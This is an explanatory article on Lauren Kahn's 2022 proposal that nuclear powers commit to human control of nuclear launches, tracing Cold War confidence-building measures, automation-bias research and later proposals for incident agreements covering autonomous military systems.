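# Lauren Kahn's "Mending the Broken Arrow" and confidence-building measures for military AI

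## Nuclear accidents, Cold War safeguards and the first AI proposals, to 2021

Lauren Kahn's *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* is a short policy article on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons, published in November 2022 in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine. Kahn was then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. She proposed that the five major nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) jointly declare that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. She also proposed that they keep those weapons off uncrewed vehicles, whether remotely controlled or autonomous. The proposal draws on measures that the United States and the Soviet Union worked out between 1963 and 1972 to avoid a war neither wanted, and on papers that Kahn and a few colleagues wrote in 2020 and 2021 to adapt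 those measures to AI.

### Accidents and false alarms

"Broken arrow" is the US military's term for an accident that involves a nuclear weapon, or parts of one, without creating a risk of nuclear war. Examples include a bomber crashing with a bomb aboard or a weapon rolling off a ship and sinking. The military uses a separate term, "Nucflash", for a possible detonation or another incident that might lead to war (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Broken Arrow Accidents*, 2016).

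The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (1981) gives the official count of American accidents, 32 between 1950 and 1980. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* post (2013), an explosion in Arkansas in September 1980 prompted the report. During routine maintenance, a repairman dropped a wrench socket into a missile silo, where it punctured a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one man but leaving the warhead intact.

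The number of accidents depends on the definition. The Pentagon's researchers left out a warhead that fell eight feet off a Navy missile, because it was only dented. Kahn writes of hundreds of accidents, and the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 US weapons were involved in some kind of incident between 1950 and 1968. None of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's shorter list produced even a partial nuclear explosion, and 27 of them involved aircraft.

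One of those aircraft, a B-52 on airborne alert, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961. Airborne alert kept armed bombers aloft so that a Soviet first strike could not destroy them all on the ground. The B-52 leaked fuel, its right wing failed, and two hydrogen bombs of three to four megatons each fell out. The National Security Archive, in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), reconstructed what happened inside the bombs from a report by Sandia, the laboratory that analysed the wreckage. The breakup pulled out safing pins that a person was supposed to pull, and both bombs began their arming sequences. One came down nearly whole by parachute, and its arm/safe switch, still set to "safe", prevented an explosion. The other fell free, and the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts that a detonation required.

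Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, later said that "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. Other specialists deny that the bombs came close to detonating. Bill Stevens, a retired Sandia safety engineer, thought the two camps were describing the same event, which could be called a bomb working as designed or a bomb in which every switch but one had operated. The Pentagon's researchers left the pins and switches out of their 1981 summary.

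Five years later, another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, Spain. Conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on the ground and scattered radioactive material, and American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. After another crash at Thule, Greenland, the Air Force ended airborne alert in 1968, partly because of the accidents and partly because the flights were expensive and missiles had taken over much of their purpose. Only one of the 32 accidents happened after 1968. Around the same time, American safety specialists set a new standard for weapon design, which, like ending the flights, the United States could do without consulting the Soviet Union. Under the standard, the yearly risk of an accidental detonation across an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more should not exceed one in a million.

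In a false warning of attack, unlike a weapons accident, nothing happens to the weapons themselves. The early-warning system, meaning the sensors and analysis a government uses to detect an attack, reports missiles that do not exist, and leaders may respond by launching real ones. Kahn's main example is a false warning, although the "broken arrow" in her title is a term for an accident involving a nuclear weapon. In 1983, a Soviet alarm indicated an American nuclear attack, but Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov did not trust the system and reported the alarm up the chain of command as an error. Better switches inside a bomb would not have helped Petrov, who needed reasons to doubt the system and a position in which his superiors would take his doubt into account.

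An accident can also cause a false alarm, though. As early as 1959, a Sandia study warned that other governments might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a surprise attack. Whether they do depends on what they know and believe at the time, which a country cannot determine by engineering its own weapons to be safer.

### Measures short of arms control

Diplomats use the term confidence-building measures (CBMs) for voluntary steps, such as notification, communication or a rule of conduct, that rivals take to reduce the risk of a war neither intends. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adopt Marie-France Desjardins's division of CBMs into four kinds. Governments can share information and keep lines of communication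 open. They can admit inspectors, or invite observers to an exercise that might otherwise look like preparation for an attack. They can agree on "rules of the road" for forces that meet. They can also limit what their forces do and how ready they are, for instance by keeping certain units out of a disputed area.

Horowitz and Scharre use "arms control" to mean agreements to forgo certain weapons, or certain features or uses of them. A hotline is a confidence-building measure (CBM) that doesn't restrict any weapons. The two categories overlap somewhat, because Horowitz and Scharre also discuss a promise to keep nuclear weapons off drones as a CBM, although it is a promise not to field something.

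Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are weaker than arms control, but governments find them easier to accept. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control often fails because a state must open itself to monitoring to show that it is keeping to a limit, and the monitoring may expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in war. CBMs can require much less openness. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shoker, Reddie and colleagues add that such measures are often non-binding, that governments can easily revise or drop them, and that they can start small and become formal rules later. A sceptic would reply that if governments can easily drop these measures, they will do so in a crisis, when the measures are needed.

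### The hotline, the accidents agreement and the rules at sea

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed both superpowers that they urgently needed a faster way to communicate. The Soviet Union had already proposed better communication between heads of government, but only as part of a larger programme. In December 1962, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the United States proposed a list of risk-reducing measures that governments could adopt together or one at a time, including a direct link between capitals. The two sides signed a memorandum on the link in June 1963. The link let each leader ask the other about an alarming event, or explain one before the other side drew its own conclusion. It remained in use after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in October 2016 Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election,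 according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

Having a hotline did not oblige either government to use it, but the next agreement required them to do so in certain situations. It grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where a special working group considered the danger of accidental war, and both governments signed it on 30 September 1971. The U.S. Department of State published the text of the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* with a short history. Two of its nine brief articles correspond quite closely to the distinction between accidents and false alarms.

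Article 2 requires each side to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and so create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must try to render it harmless or destroy it. Article 3 requires each side to notify the other if its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or if something interferes with that system, where this could create a risk of war. Other articles require advance notice of missile launches that go beyond national territory in the other side's direction, and make the hotline the main channel for urgent messages.

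Article 2 sets a high threshold. A broken arrow, by definition, creates no risk of nuclear war, so most of the 32 American accidents would not have required a message. The weakness of Article 3 is that an officer or leader who thinks missiles may be on their way is meant to consult the government that appears to have fired them. The agreement was twelve years old when Petrov's alarm sounded, but in Kahn's account Petrov's judgement broke the chain of errors, and a message to Washington played no part.

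American and Soviet warships shadowed and harassed each other at sea, and a collision could have started a larger conflict. The two governments began negotiations in 1967 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave the navies ways to communicate the presence of submarines and the movements of surface ships, and set up regular consultations. Captains had to follow the rules every day, not only in an emergency, and each side could see whether the other's captains did so.

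### How well they worked

It is hard to find direct evidence that these agreements prevented a war, because nobody can observe a war that did not happen. Horowitz and Scharre speak of the "perceived success" of the 1972 agreement but give no count of incidents before and after it. Governments did, however, find the measures worth keeping and extending. Thirty-five states wrote the CBM concept into the Helsinki accords of 1975. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, filling gaps that the U.S. Department of State notes in the 1971 and 1972 agreements. These decisions are some evidence that the participants found the measures useful, though governments can also keep a measure because it requires little of them.

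CBMs have had mixed results outside the US-Soviet relationship. India and China had a series of CBMs for their disputed Himalayan border, but their troops still clashed there in 2020. Both sides generally refrained from using firearms, in keeping with agreements of 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre judge that this norm probably reduced the number of deaths. It is hard to know how much the agreements contributed to this restraint, because two nuclear-armed neighbours had other reasons not to start shooting.

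Similar efforts in cyberspace have done worse. Governments could not agree on basic definitions, and some preferred not to be constrained. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that CBMs depend on a shared interest and cannot create one. Washington and Moscow both wanted to prevent nuclear war from starting without a deliberate decision. It was unclear whether today's military powers shared an equally definite goal for AI.

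### Carrying the idea over to AI

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney's *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in the foreign-policy journal Orbis, was an early attempt at an answer. They argue that rivals learn the unwritten rules of warfare partly by fighting. Until a new technology has been used in combat, states cannot be certain how it changes those rules, and this uncertainty is itself dangerous. Talks modelled on the Cold War measures might teach states some of this sooner and with less harm. But the three concluded from the conditions that produced the early CBMs that the same measures would probably fail today unless governments adapted them.

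Part of the difficulty is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Horowitz and Scharre compare it to computers or the internal combustion engine, since it is used in recruitment offices as well as on the battlefield. "It's not like we had arms control for electricity," Horowitz said at a panel in March 2021 (CNAS, *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). Diplomacy was also making little progress. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told the same panel that states had planned 25 days of talks on autonomous weapons for 2020 and 2021 but had so far held five, and that some governments had stayed away because the session was partly online.

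In October 2021 Horowitz and Kahn published another paper, *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures*, in The Washington Quarterly. It separates three ways AI might lead states into a war they did not want, a distinction that Shoker and colleagues summarise.

In this scheme, an accident is a malfunction of the AI system. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and there are hardly any examples of some events, such as nuclear attacks. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a system may perform well in the laboratory but fail badly when conditions change. They expected competition to make this worse, because each military has a reason to cut testing short if it fears its rival will deploy first.

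Inadvertent escalation occurs when actions worsen a conflict without being intended to. Horowitz and Kahn trace it to leaders or operators who use AI systems inappropriately, which can happen even when the software works as designed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can lead to such misuse. Leaders or operators might also send an autonomous system, one that chooses some of its actions without further human input, into a tense border area beyond radio range. If politicians then settle the dispute, they may be unable to recall the system.

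Unintentional conflict arises from bad signalling. If an autonomous vehicle fires on another country's forces, that country's government has to decide whether the attack was a deliberate signal or a malfunction, and the government that sent the vehicle may not know either. Horowitz and Scharre concede that human crews pose the same problem, but a crew at least has intentions that one can ask about.

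A single episode could easily involve all three. The distinction is useful mainly because the remedies differ. Malfunctions call for better testing, misuse for better training and doctrine, and misread signals for communication. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement deal almost entirely with misuse and misreading. Few Cold War measures were designed to make the other side's equipment more reliable, so the CNAS report had less precedent to draw on in that area.

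Horowitz and Scharre listed many possible measures, which they called preliminary ideas for discussion and did not advocate outright. These ranged from academic exchanges to an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, possibly with a hotline, and included the two nuclear measures that Kahn would later adopt. Soon afterward, in March 2021, the congressionally appointed National Security Commission on AI took up several of the ideas. It recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, then seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Horowitz and Scharre had both advised the commission, so its endorsement was not quite independent. Horowitz and Kahn had meanwhile urged the new Biden administration to pursue international cooperation on military AI alongside American military leadership.

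### The testing dilemma

The proposals on testing have a problem that their authors openly acknowledge but do not solve. If the United States publishes how it tests military AI, or helps write international standards for such tests, rival militaries could catch more faults before deployment. Their systems would then cause fewer accidents, but they would also work better against American forces in wartime. A government therefore has to decide whether it fears an adversary's reliable weapons more than its unreliable ones.

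Horowitz and Scharre suggest a compromise modelled on how the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons. The US promotes strict review as a norm but does not share its reviews of particular weapons. A government could similarly outline its testing process and withhold the technical methods. This would help a rival less, but it would also improve safety less, because an outline of the process would not help the rival find many bugs.

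Shoker and colleagues are more hopeful about the large general-purpose models that commercial laboratories build. They argue that safety research is separate from performance research, so laboratories can share the first and keep the second private. The argument seems sound for a technique that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. It is much weaker for a targeting system or an autonomous boat, where a fault that might start a war by accident may also make the machine useless in combat.

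The 1971 agreement had not required either side to make this choice. Its first article commits each side to maintain and improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", and neither has to show the other how. A government can likewise pledge that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons without teaching its rivals anything about testing.

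## The November 2022 article and its case for human control of nuclear weapons

Kahn wrote *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, while Vladimir Putin was threatening to use nuclear weapons if outside powers intervened directly. Kahn argued that all the nuclear powers, even those on opposite sides of the war, had reason to fear a nuclear accident or miscalculation involving AI, and that this shared fear made an agreement possible. The article does not propose a hotline or a commitment to notify rivals of accidents. Its main example is Petrov's false alarm of 1983 rather than a broken arrow.

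### How AI could enter nuclear forces

Kahn expected militaries to bring AI into three parts of their nuclear forces. In early warning, they could use computer vision to spot unusual movements of troops or equipment, and other software to sort intelligence quickly and try to predict what a rival would do with its nuclear weapons. In nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons and give the orders, algorithms could recommend changes of alert level in a crisis. Uncrewed vehicles could also carry the weapons themselves.

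States have reasons to want all of this. Algorithms process data faster than people, so a military can gain speed by taking people out of the process. They also spare people dull, repetitive work. An aircraft or submarine without a crew can travel further, stay out longer and be harder for an enemy to destroy. That would strengthen a state's second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack), and a government that is sure it can retaliate has less to fear from a surprise attack. Kahn grants that AI might in theory even make broken arrows less likely by reducing human error.

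Kahn worries that small failures could cascade into large ones as systems grow more complex and operators lose control of them. Suppose warning software trained on poor data mistakes a military exercise for preparations to attack. Command software uses the warning to recommend a higher alert level, which the rival's software then detects. Each step involves a modest error or none, but both sides end up closer to war. Afterwards, neither government may be able to tell whether the software acted as planned.

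Kahn would have preferred to put the remedy in a multilateral treaty, but she thought tension between the nuclear powers made one unlikely and doubted that governments knew enough to write one. Militaries had barely begun to use machine learning, so rigid rules might prove unsuitable later or even reduce stability. A joint declaration by the five major nuclear powers would not be legally binding, and they could revise it as the technology changed.

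### The two commitments

Under the article's proposal, the nuclear powers would first agree always to keep a human in the loop in nuclear command and control, with "final human confirmation required for a nuclear launch". With a human in the loop, a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. The nuclear powers would also agree to avoid placing nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, especially autonomous ones. Both commitments support positive human control, the requirement that nuclear weapons be used only when a person deliberately decides to use them.

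Horowitz and Scharre had set out both ideas more precisely in their 2021 CNAS report. Their launch rule expressly excluded any automatic trigger for nuclear weapons. Their platform rule covered only recoverable vehicles, such as bombers and submarines, and not missiles or bombs. They explained that a state might want the platform rule as well as the launch rule because a crew has physical access to the weapon, and so remains a last check if the software fails or a hacker breaks into the communications link.

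According to Kahn, neither commitment would require a state to give up anything it already had. Human confirmation had been standard practice for decades, and she wrote that no country yet used machine learning in its early warning, command and control or nuclear-armed platforms. Officials had already made similar statements. In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected giving algorithms control over American nuclear weapons.

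Even if every government already does what the declaration would ask, the declaration would be useful in the future, when better technology may make automation more tempting. Horowitz and Scharre observe that officials can cite published principles in internal arguments. A presidential promise would presumably help an officer who opposes an automated launch system.

### Five test cases

The Soviet Union developed its Perimeter system, or "dead hand", to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, once someone had switched the system on, its sensors looked for the radiation, seismic shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the system found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Horowitz (2026),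 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that specialists still disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. If the official still had to decide whether to launch, Perimeter would satisfy a rule of final human confirmation, but rather weakly, because the machine determined when to hand over authority and the official might know little beyond the sensor readings.

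The American B-21 bomber is designed to fly with or without a crew. The Air Force has indicated that the bomber will carry nuclear weapons only when a person is flying it, which meets both commitments. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. But compliance depends on Air Force policy rather than the aircraft's design, so a later administration could reverse the policy without building anything new.

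American and Russian nuclear forces rely mainly on ballistic missiles, which carry no crew, so a literal ban on uncrewed delivery would outlaw most of those forces. Kahn exempts missiles because a human chain of command, from the national leader down to the launch officers, must authorize their use. Horowitz and Scharre exempt them because they do not return after launch. Both reasons clearly apply to missiles, but Poseidon is harder to classify.

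Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone, which Kahn cites as an example of how new systems can be hard to classify. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre discussed it under its earlier name, Status-6, as one of the platforms that an agreement could prohibit. But their rule exempts one-way weapons, and Horowitz has since called Poseidon "more a torpedo than a platform", so a government could argue that the rule does not apply to it. Poseidon also poses a problem for the launch rule, because in theory it could wait for years near an enemy's coast. A person would confirm its departure from port long before anyone decided to attack, so the rule would mean little unless "launch" also covered the later order to strike. Kahn's article leaves this open. As of spring 2026, according to Horowitz, it was still disputed whether the system existed and how close it was to deployment.

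The last case is an AI warning system that detects what it classifies as incoming missiles and advises a human, who then decides. This fully satisfies the launch rule, but it is also the case most like 1983, when a computerised Soviet warning system called Oko raised the false alarm and human leaders would still have had to order any retaliation. A rule about launches would have protected the leaders' role but not that of Petrov, whose judgement mattered earlier, before the alarm reached them. Kahn and Horowitz write that he reported a malfunction, while Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to report the warning at all.

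Kahn does call more broadly for "human engagement in early warning", which would seem to cover someone in Petrov's position. But she doesn't define engagement, and an officer who reads the machine's assessment and presses a button to forward it is engaged in some sense. The US Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, published about a week before her article, was slightly stronger. It committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" plausibly includes early warning. But neither text requires the officer to have separate evidence or time to look at it.

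### Whether the human would overrule the machine

A human who always accepts the machine's advice adds nothing to safety. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an attack is under way in one of every million checks a warning system makes. The system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. In a billion checks, it would catch 990 of 1,000 real attacks and produce about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. An officer who deferred to the machine nine times in ten, and judged perfectly the rest of the time, would stop only a tenth of the false alarms.

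A second sensor would help a great deal. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, an alarm from both would be real about half the time. But independent errors may be hard to achieve with machine learning. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated data, and two systems trained on similar simulations could easily make the same mistakes.

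Kahn has also studied how often people actually defer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: the five major nuclear powers plus Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

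Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Their interpretation fits these rates, but the main measure counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. It shows how much people rely on advice, and only indirectly how often they rely on it too much. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

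A follow-up study addresses some of these problems. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted how often people switched to follow wrong advice. The cadets did so in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public sample in 9.0%. In a model that covered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, AI background and other differences, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

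This is encouraging, although it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, they already knew more about AI, and they took the test three years after the public did. The researchers also had to leave out the harder rounds, where a key feature of the aircraft was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice by eye. An officer watching for missiles may often be unable to check it either.

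Evidence from civilian settings is mixed too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, which suggests that some earlier results came from participants with little reason to be careful. Effort also seems to matter. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

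People can also trust a machine too little. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public (45.1%). Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Horowitz suggests, though, that a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias. The calculation above partly supports this, since most alarms in it are false, but an officer who dismissed every alarm would make the warning system useless.

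Human confirmation therefore seems worthwhile but not enough on its own. Its value depends on whether the officer has training, time and an independent way to check the alarm, and Kahn's two commitments guarantee none of these. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that governments must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

### States that fear decapitation

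Some states may want automatic retaliation because they believe an enemy's first strike could kill their leaders, which strategists call decapitation, and leave no one to order a response. Horowitz and Scharre add that leaders who trust an automated system can wait when a warning is ambiguous, because retaliation will follow even if they die. Without such a system, they might feel pressure to launch at once, possibly in response to a false alarm. A ban on automated launch could therefore increase the risk of a mistaken launch, which it aims to reduce.

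The same reasoning applies to uncrewed platforms. For a country with few nuclear weapons, a submarine that could stay hidden at sea for months or longer might be the most reliable way to retaliate. Horowitz and Scharre reply that governments find it easier to give up something they haven't yet deployed, and that they could reverse the decision if such platforms later proved necessary and safe. Allowing for reversal makes it easier for governments to sign the commitment, but also to abandon it later.

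In 2026, Horowitz turned the objection into a prediction that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. The United States has been cautious, while Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation even more tempting. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may want fewer people who could refuse an order to launch. He presents this as theory, since there is hardly any evidence yet on what states will do.

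If he is right, Kahn's proposal is aimed partly at the wrong countries, because North Korea and Pakistan, the states with the strongest motive to automate, are not among the five powers she wants to sign. The five could still set an example, and Russia's signature would matter.

Automation might also appeal to a state that wants to frighten others. Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, about a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries that might help. They found some evidence, which they call somewhat inconsistent, that automation made a nuclear threat more credible or more effective. Like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel, a state that automates its threat gives up the ability to back down. Horowitz and Scharre had earlier doubted that anyone would believe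 a government's claim to have built a machine its leaders could not stop. The experiments give some reason to think people might believe it, at least when answering a survey.

### Checking compliance

Outsiders cannot see whether a human must approve a nuclear launch. Inspectors could count missiles or check a bomber for a cockpit, but whether human approval is required depends on software and secret procedures, which a government could change after the inspectors left. Even a cockpit may not show that a crew will be aboard, since the B-21 bomber has one but is designed to allow uncrewed flight.

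Proponents think verification matters less for human control of nuclear weapons than for most arms control. When a state agrees to limit its missiles and a rival cheats, the rival gains a military advantage. But a state that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons usually does so because it fears losing control of them, and it would want to do so whatever its rivals did. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that verification is desirable but may not be a precondition, and that a rival's cheating would do relatively little harm.

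This is convincing about military advantage, but it leaves out another risk. If a rival secretly automates its launch decisions and the system malfunctions, the state that kept its promise may still suffer a nuclear attack. It may also have planned for a crisis on the false assumption that someone on the other side could pause and reconsider. An unverified pledge can't remove the danger of such an attack, but that danger would exist without the pledge too. A government can therefore reasonably sign one, provided it doesn't treat the rival's signature as proof of compliance.

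### Whether the 2022 premise still holds

Kahn argues that states would give up nothing by making the commitments, partly because, by her account, no country used machine learning in early warning, nuclear command and control or nuclear-armed platforms. No clear public evidence contradicts this, but it has become harder to state with confidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades, and predicts that the use of machine learning will grow.

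The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* comes closest to a counterexample. It reports that the United States already uses "simpler forms of AI" in areas including early-warning sensors, though that phrase could mean machine learning or older software that follows fixed rules. American commanders have spoken openly about wanting more AI. In August 2024, General Anthony Cotton of US Strategic Command ruled out automated launch but said that machine learning could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data (The Washington Times, 2024). In 2026, Horowitz still saw only "nascent evidence, at best" of how militaries would bring recent advances in AI into their nuclear systems.

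A state could keep the launch commitment while using machine learning for early warning, since an algorithm can look for missiles while a person must still order any response. Kahn's broader call for human engagement in early warning would be harder to meet once militaries depend on such algorithms. A meaningful requirement for officers to check the algorithms independently could slow warnings or require more staff, and governments would then be promising more than they already do.

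## Incident agreements and hotlines for autonomous weapons, from 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an unarmed American MQ-9 Reaper surveillance drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* that the jets dumped fuel on the drone, flew in front of it and made 19 close passes before one of them hit its rear propeller. American operators then brought the drone down in the sea. The collision was the first direct physical contact between the two countries' forces since Russia launched its full-scale war on Ukraine a year earlier.

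Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, denied that the fighters had touched the drone. Moscow also complained that the Reaper carried no transponders, which broadcast an aircraft's identity and position, and that it had entered a zone Russia had set aside for the war. The Pentagon released video of the fighters dumping fuel and crossing the drone's path.

The collision involved no autonomous systems. Russian pilots flew the fighters, and Kahn notes that American operators directed the Reaper's every move, including the final crash. The incident still exposed a problem with the existing rules for such encounters, which assume that there are people aboard.

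### Rules written for crews

American and Russian ships and aircraft are supposed to follow the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement when they meet. Thomas Shugart, a former American submarine officer who works with CNAS, argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the fighters would have violated it "if the aircraft had been crewed".

The United States and China have their own rules for encounters at sea and in the air, chiefly a 2014 memorandum and a 2015 supplement on aircraft. Shugart found that the memorandum's definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under these rules, commanders should not shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but there is no matching rule against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The two sides also agreed not to board or salvage each other's military vessels without consent. If uncrewed craft fall outside the definitions, that promise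 did not clearly cover the American underwater drone that a Chinese vessel seized in 2016.

Other rules are hard for an uncrewed vessel to follow. Some require a round-the-clock lookout, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, and a drone may lack the equipment to answer a call on the usual radio frequencies.

### The proposed agreement

Kahn opened her June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, with the Reaper collision. She argued that military practice is based on people making life-and-death decisions on the spot, or at least in real time. When a partly or fully autonomous system has an accident, governments have no established procedure for determining responsibility and de-escalating. Kahn proposed that they agree on one in advance, in an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 rules. It would contain basic guidelines,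 along with protocols to make each side's conduct more transparent and reduce the risk of a fatal misunderstanding.

Kahn thought the timing was good because militaries were already using AI, including in Ukraine, but had not yet settled what their future systems would look like. That uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Horowitz and Scharre note that around 1900 governments correctly foresaw dangers from air-delivered weapons and poison gas, but often wrote rules that didn't suit the forms those weapons eventually took. Basic guidelines are less likely to go out of date than detailed ones, but they leave more room for dispute after a collision.

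In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre had already outlined what such an agreement might contain, including a possible hotline. Besides the 1972 agreement, they drew on maritime prize law, the rules European states developed over several centuries for ships at war. A captain months from home had to know which ships he could attack, which markings to look for and how to treat a captured crew. An autonomous vehicle out of radio contact is in a similar position because it can act only on earlier instructions.

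Horowitz and Scharre's central idea is to write rules about what a vehicle visibly does. A rival cannot inspect a drone's code but can see how close the drone comes to other ships and aircraft and whether it gives way. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but they think the parties would need to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

Governments could add several provisions to these rules of the road. They could tell each other when they plan to send autonomous systems into a disputed area, and their militaries could consult about any questions, possibly over a real-time hotline. They could also keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as a demilitarized zone or an airliner route. But the places where an encounter is most dangerous are often disputed, and a government may fear that keeping its systems out would weaken its claim.

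Paint, lights or a radio signal could show how autonomous a vehicle is. This is complicated because many systems switch between modes, and "levels of autonomy" are vague even to specialists. An owner could also give a false signal. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

Finally, states could adopt a "shoot-second" posture, under which an autonomous system fires only if it is fired on first. One country could announce this alone and suggest that others do the same. If everyone followed the rule and every machine worked, no exchange of fire would begin. But the rule relies on the machine to recognise an attack. If one drone mistakes a flare for a missile and fires, the other may fire back, as the rule allows, and both governments may believe that they obeyed the rule.

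### The Black Sea collision under such an agreement

If the United States and Russia had had such an agreement in March 2023, the United States would have told Russia before the flight that it planned to send Reapers over that part of the Black Sea. Russia would probably have objected, given the zone it had declared, and notice would not have settled whether the zone was lawful. But Antonov said that the fighters had taken off to identify an intruder, and that explanation would have been weaker if Russia had already known the drone was coming or if the drone had broadcast its identity.

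Once the fighters arrived, a ban on dangerous manoeuvres that explicitly covered uncrewed aircraft would have applied. A ban on blinding sensors might also have covered the dumping of fuel. The United States could have supported its complaint with the drone's video without revealing anything about the drone's software. The shoot-second rule would not have applied to an unarmed Reaper. For an armed autonomous drone, the designers would have had to decide beforehand whether a splash of fuel or a collision counts as being fired on.

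After the collision, an American officer could have called a Russian counterpart within minutes. In fact, US Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin spoke to Russian defence minister Sergei Shoigu the next day, in what Arab News reported was their first call since October. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also spoke to his Russian counterpart. A quicker call could have established that the drone was unarmed and that people were controlling it and ditching it on purpose. The two militaries could have discussed the rest later, in a meeting like their navies' 2017 annual review of the 1972 agreement, held in Rhode Island and described in U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017).

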